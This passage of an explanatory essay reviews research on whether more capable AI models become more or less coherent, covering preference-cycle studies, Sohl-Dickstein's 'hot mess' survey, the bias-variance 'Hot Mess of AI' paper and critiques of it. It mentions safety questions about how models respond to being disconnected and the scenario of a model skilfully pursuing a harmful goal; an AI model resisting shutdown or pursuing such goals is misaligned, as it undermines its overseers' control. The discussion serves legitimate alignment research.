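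A correlation depends on how much the members of a group differ. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose a wide range of models, including one with 8 billion parameters and some of the best models of early 2026. If the models' scores had been only a quarter as spread out, the standard correction for a restricted range would lower the correlation from 0.67 to about 0.22, which is close to the figure for people. This assumes that the relation is linear and that the scatter stays the same. Nobody knows whether people differ a quarter as much as these models do, because there is no common scale, so the range could explain the whole difference between the two correlations.

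The models' scores also average over far more choices, which reduces the effect of random variation. Each participant in the Dutch study made 25 budget choices, while each model chose one question from each of 900 pairs. If 25 choices give a reliability of 0.5, as assumed earlier for the human tests, 900 similar choices would give about 0.97. That alone would raise a correlation of 0.2 to about 0.28. The ability measures differ in the same way, since the Dutch participants answered only three reflection questions, while a capability index combines whole benchmarks.

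The sample of models also has fewer independent cases than a household survey. If the 20 models were independent, a correlation of −0.67 would have a 95% interval from about −0.86 to −0.32. But 15 of them came from five companies, and models from one company usually share data and training methods, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models, even those from different companies, became more similar as capability increased, and they suspect overlapping training text is the cause. If the best models have all learned much the same ranking from much the same text, their coherence is closer to one observation than to several. Their coherence could also depend more on that text than on capability, in which case a highly capable system trained on different material might not be coherent.

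Finally, the more capable models are also newer. In the study by Wang and colleagues, release date had a correlation of −0.69 with the rate of cycles, almost the same as capability did. Newer models have had more training and different training, and many reason before they answer, so we can't tell from the correlation which of these changes reduced the cycles. Wang and colleagues don't claim that capability is the cause.

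Comparing models of the same generation from one company avoids part of this problem, since the models are about the same age and probably had similar training. The three sizes of GPT-5.4 are the best example so far. Three models are too few to settle anything, but the largest was less coherent than the middle one on the test of improved outcomes, with or without reasoning.

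## Claims that more intelligent systems are less coherent

Some researchers expect AI systems to become less coherent as they become more intelligent. In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. He points out that people are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they change their goals and sabotage their own plans. When language models misbehave, they are usually doing something ill-conceived that depends on minor details, such as how the user phrased the request, and are almost never pursuing a clear goal of their own.

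His general reason is that complex systems are harder to control than simple ones. Acting only to maximize one utility function is a very tight constraint, and he expects it to get harder to satisfy as a system becomes more intelligent and therefore more complex.

### A survey of 60 organisms, people, institutions and models

To test the theory, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 people he knew. All had or were studying for a PhD, and all had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 in all. Five then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He did not tell them his theory, and nobody ranked both qualities, so the raters could not make the two rankings fit their own views about AI.

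The question about coherence covered how well a single fixed utility function could explain each entity's behaviour, how well that behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. This is close to the most demanding standard of coherence, which is expected-utility maximization with unchanging goals.

Within each of three groups (living creatures, institutions and AI models), the entities that some raters judged more intelligent tended to be judged less coherent by others. No single trend fit all three groups, because raters judged models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

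The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein reports that the trend is larger than the statistical uncertainty but says the disagreement should make people suspicious of what the question measured. Some of the intelligence rankings were also odd. Only two of the five raters placed GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, above an oak tree. At least one rater put every institution above every individual person because they had no better way to compare them.

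The ranking of people would be the most useful part to compare with the human experiments, but little can be learned from it. The volunteer who listed them was uncomfortable naming anyone stupid, so the list included only people of average intelligence or above. A reader who looked at the people separately saw little sign of the trend.

Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and gives several reasons it could mislead. Raters may find it harder to tell what clever creatures are trying to do. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone, for example, but people understand fewer of the crow's actions. The trend could also reverse at some level of intelligence, if very intelligent agents examine their own behaviour and make it more consistent.

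He adds that an agent could become more effective while becoming less coherent. Suppose one agent has 100 units of capability and applies half of them towards its goals, while another has 300 units and applies a third. The second agent is less coherent, but it applies 100 units towards its goals, compared with 50 for the first. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, similarly argues that amoebas may well be more coherent than people, but people still kill them in huge numbers with bleach.

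### Simplicity and coherence

Other commenters in the discussion argue that the raters confused coherence with simplicity. A ball rolling down a hill is easily described as minimizing its potential energy, but it isn't good at pursuing goals. An oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water would never pull the lever, however dry it was. Raters might still consider an oak more coherent than a rat, because a simpler description covers nearly everything the oak does. The short shopping program that earns a perfect CCEI by always splitting its money in half likewise needs little ability to be coherent.

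People may also hold more intelligent agents to a higher standard. Someone who leaves a window open with the heating on seems disorganized because she could have closed it. A thermostat that keeps heating the same room wastes as much energy, but people don't call it incoherent, because it can't close windows. An agent with more options has more ways to look disorganized, even if it achieves its goals more often than a simpler agent.

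These objections seem strong enough to explain the trend among organisms. They show only that the rankings are poor evidence about whether intelligence makes animals more or less coherent.

### How choosing well-known examples can create a trend

Another objection is that people asked to list institutions will think of ones they have heard of, and both intelligence and coherence may help an institution become well known. This can create a negative correlation between the two traits among the listed institutions, even if there is none among institutions in general.

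Suppose nine companies each score 1, 2 or 3 for intelligence and 1, 2 or 3 for coherence, with one company for every combination. Across all nine, intelligence and coherence are unrelated. Now suppose a company becomes well known only if its two scores add up to at least 4.

| | Coherence 1 | Coherence 2 | Coherence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intelligence 1** | Obscure | Obscure | Well known |
| **Intelligence 2** | Obscure | Well known | Well known |
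| **Intelligence 3** | Well known | Well known | Well known |

Among the six well-known companies, average coherence falls from 3 to 2.5 to 2 as intelligence rises, and the correlation between the two scores is −0.5. This trend appears because the sample leaves out companies that score badly on both, which nobody has heard of, and not because intelligence makes any of these companies less coherent.

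The commenter who raised this objection did not think it applied to the animals and plants. But it could apply to the lists of people and models, because Sohl-Dickstein asked for well-known ones.

Selection could also affect studies that don't rely on anyone's opinion. Another commenter in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argues that training selects for something like intelligence multiplied by coherence, since a system needs both to compete. If developers release only models that score well on this combination, the released models could show a trade-off between intelligence and coherence even if there is none among all the models they could build.

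### Splitting error into bias and variance

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses measurements of language models instead of opinions. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers, and the method follows a suggestion in a footnote to his essay.

The method is to give a model the same question many times and compare its answers with the correct one. Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the correct answer. Variance is the average squared distance between the model's individual answers and their own average. The two add up to the average squared error:

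error = bias² + variance.

Error incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its mistakes scatter evenly around the correct answer.

Suppose a model estimates the length of a one-metre plank from a photograph. It answers 1.2 metres half the time and 1.4 metres the other half. Its average answer is 1.3 metres, so its squared bias is 0.3² = 0.09. Each answer is 0.1 away from the average, so the variance is 0.1² = 0.01. The total error is the sum of the two, 0.1, and the error incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, 0.01/0.1 = 0.1.

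A better model answers 0.98 metres half the time and 1.04 the other half. Its average is 1.01, so its squared bias is 0.01² = 0.0001, and its variance is 0.03² = 0.0009. The error incoherence is 0.9, although the total error is a hundred times smaller. A high score therefore means that a model's mistakes differ from one attempt to the next, not that they are numerous or large.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. These were leading reasoning models in the summer of 2025, though much more capable ones have appeared since. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing software bugs, and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 attempts at each question. On every task, error incoherence was higher when the models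 reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Averaging several independent answers reduces their variance. With nine answers from the better plank model, the variance would fall from 0.0009 to 0.0001 and the error incoherence from 0.9 to 0.5. This works for estimates, but an agent can't use averaging to correct an action it has already taken, such as deleting the wrong file.

### Question difficulty and the length of reasoning

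Models reason for longer on harder questions, and harder questions cause more mistakes of every kind. Difficulty may therefore explain the link between longer reasoning and incoherence, and one critic calls the result trivially obvious for this reason.

The arithmetic for pass-or-fail tasks shows how difficulty can produce the pattern. Suppose a model's code passes a test with probability *p*, and count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which add up to 1 − *p*. The error incoherence is therefore

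*p*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*) = *p*.

On a single test, error incoherence equals the pass rate. A model that always fails the test has an error incoherence of 0, and one that passes 90% of the time has an error incoherence of 0.9.

Suppose an easy set of 100 tests contains 95 that the model always passes and 5 that it never passes, perhaps because those tests are faulty. All of its error is bias, so its error incoherence is 0. In a harder set, it passes each of the 100 tests 60% of the time, so its error incoherence is 0.6. This difference comes entirely from which tests are in each set, and would exist even if the model reasoned for equally long on both.

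Hägele and colleagues tried to remove the effect of difficulty by splitting the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The two halves were about equally accurate, but error incoherence was much higher in the half with more reasoning. This is better evidence that the length of reasoning matters.

It still doesn't show that long reasoning causes the scatter. On some questions, a short argument may support only one plausible answer while a long one can support several, so longer attempts would scatter more whichever model made them. A model might also reason for longer on attempts where it is less sure.

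Another experiment suggests that longer reasoning does not itself cause incoherence. Allowing more reasoning slightly reduced error incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If length were the cause, incoherence should have risen. Long reasoning seems more likely to be a sign that a model is struggling.

### Mixed results for larger models

Comparing models of different sizes bears more directly on the hot mess theory. Hägele and colleagues gave general-knowledge questions to Qwen3 models of several sizes and grouped the questions by how long one of the models reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors overall. On the questions with the shortest reasoning, their error incoherence was also lower. On the questions with the longest reasoning, bias fell faster with size than variance did, so error incoherence rose. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but the error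 incoherence of Meta's Llama 3 models did not rise with size on the questions with the longest reasoning.

The researchers also trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger models reduced bias much faster than variance, so their remaining error was more incoherent. But these models always took the same step from the same position. The variance came from starting them at 4,096 different points, so it differs from the variance among a language model's answers to one question.

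In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM argues that the paper's abstract selectively emphasizes results. The abstract mentions that larger models are more incoherent in several settings, but in most of the experiments error incoherence stayed level or fell as models got larger. For the Gemma models, it fell in four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. RobertM thinks the rises for Qwen3 look like noise.

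One of the researchers replied that error incoherence clearly rises with intelligence in two of the three settings the paper highlights. But those two are the 2023 survey and the tiny models in the bowl. In the third setting, ordinary language models, the results are mixed. So there is little evidence that greater size makes language models' errors more scattered in general, though it doesn't reliably make them less scattered on hard questions either.

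### The critics' objections and the revised paper

RobertM mainly objects that the measure has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent, while a model with almost no error could count as highly incoherent even as it skillfully pursued a harmful goal. The researcher who replied to him accepted the point about the broken model, but answered the point about the low-error model by arguing that scattered failures are still better than biased ones, because they are less likely to add up to consistent pursuit of the wrong goal.

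But bias need not come from a wrong goal. The patient who ignores how rare her disease is makes the same mistake each time, so her error is all bias, even though her goal is to stay healthy. RobertM makes this objection to the bowl experiment, arguing that the smallest models missed the lowest point because they lacked the ability to reach it, so their errors are not evidence of what a capable system would aim for.

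One of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researcher added that they had not studied whether a model's errors within a single attempt resemble one another.

The team has since revised both *The Hot Mess of AI* and its blog post. The conference listing uses the earlier term "incoherence", which the revised versions replace with "error incoherence". The blog post had claimed that greater scale "doesn't imply supercoherence", and now claims only that it doesn't imply more coherent errors. The results were originally described as "evidence" that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents, and are now described as "a piece of evidence". The revised abstract still mentions that larger models are more incoherent in several settings. RobertM also corrected his post, which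 had claimed that coherence rose with size in almost every experiment.

### Scattered errors and consistent preferences

None of this work tests expected-utility maximization, because measuring error incoherence requires a correct answer and preferences don't have one. Carol, who picks from each pair of holidays the one that better satisfies at least two of her three motives, would give the same answers every time if she made no slips, but her preferences would still form a cycle.

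Preferences can also become more coherent while error incoherence rises. Beth has a fixed ranking of the same holidays and sometimes chooses against it. If each choice is scored as right or wrong by her own ranking, her error incoherence equals the share of choices she gets right, so it rises as she follows the ranking more often.

| Choices that go against Beth's ranking | Chance that her choices form a cycle | Error incoherence |
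|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 0.80 |
| 5% | 4.75% | 0.95 |

When Beth makes fewer mistakes, she has fewer preference cycles but higher error incoherence. So the results of Hägele and colleagues are compatible with the finding that more capable language models have fewer preference cycles.

A commenter on RobertM's post notes that in games, varied behaviour can even be the best way to maximize expected utility. A goalkeeper who always dives left is easy to beat, so a good one dives unpredictably. If a researcher scored each dive against one "correct" direction, the goalkeeper's skill would look like variance.

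The questions about safety come closest to testing preferences. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two options on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected. This suggests that the model had no settled preference, but the researchers chose the example because it was one of the most variable. They also asked these questions without answer options, converted the models' written answers into lists of numbers, and measured how far apart the lists were. Answers generally varied more when the models reasoned for longer. But two answers can express the same preference in different words, so the extra variation need not be incoherence.

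Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model produces output one step at a time, and almost none of the possible rules for getting from one step to the next would keep a system moving towards a fixed goal. RobertM includes a reply, written by an AI model, that almost none of the possible rules would produce grammatical English either, yet language models do produce it. One of the researchers responded that this was the point, since developers have to work hard to get any such property.

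That seems right, and it counts against the idea that coherence comes automatically with capability. But developers are already working hard to make models succeed at long tasks. The same researcher argues that this work reduces total error but does little to push the split between bias and variance either way. For the forecast about machines, though, total error matters more than the split. A model that reliably finishes a month-long project must keep to the project's goal for a month, even if its rare failures follow no pattern.
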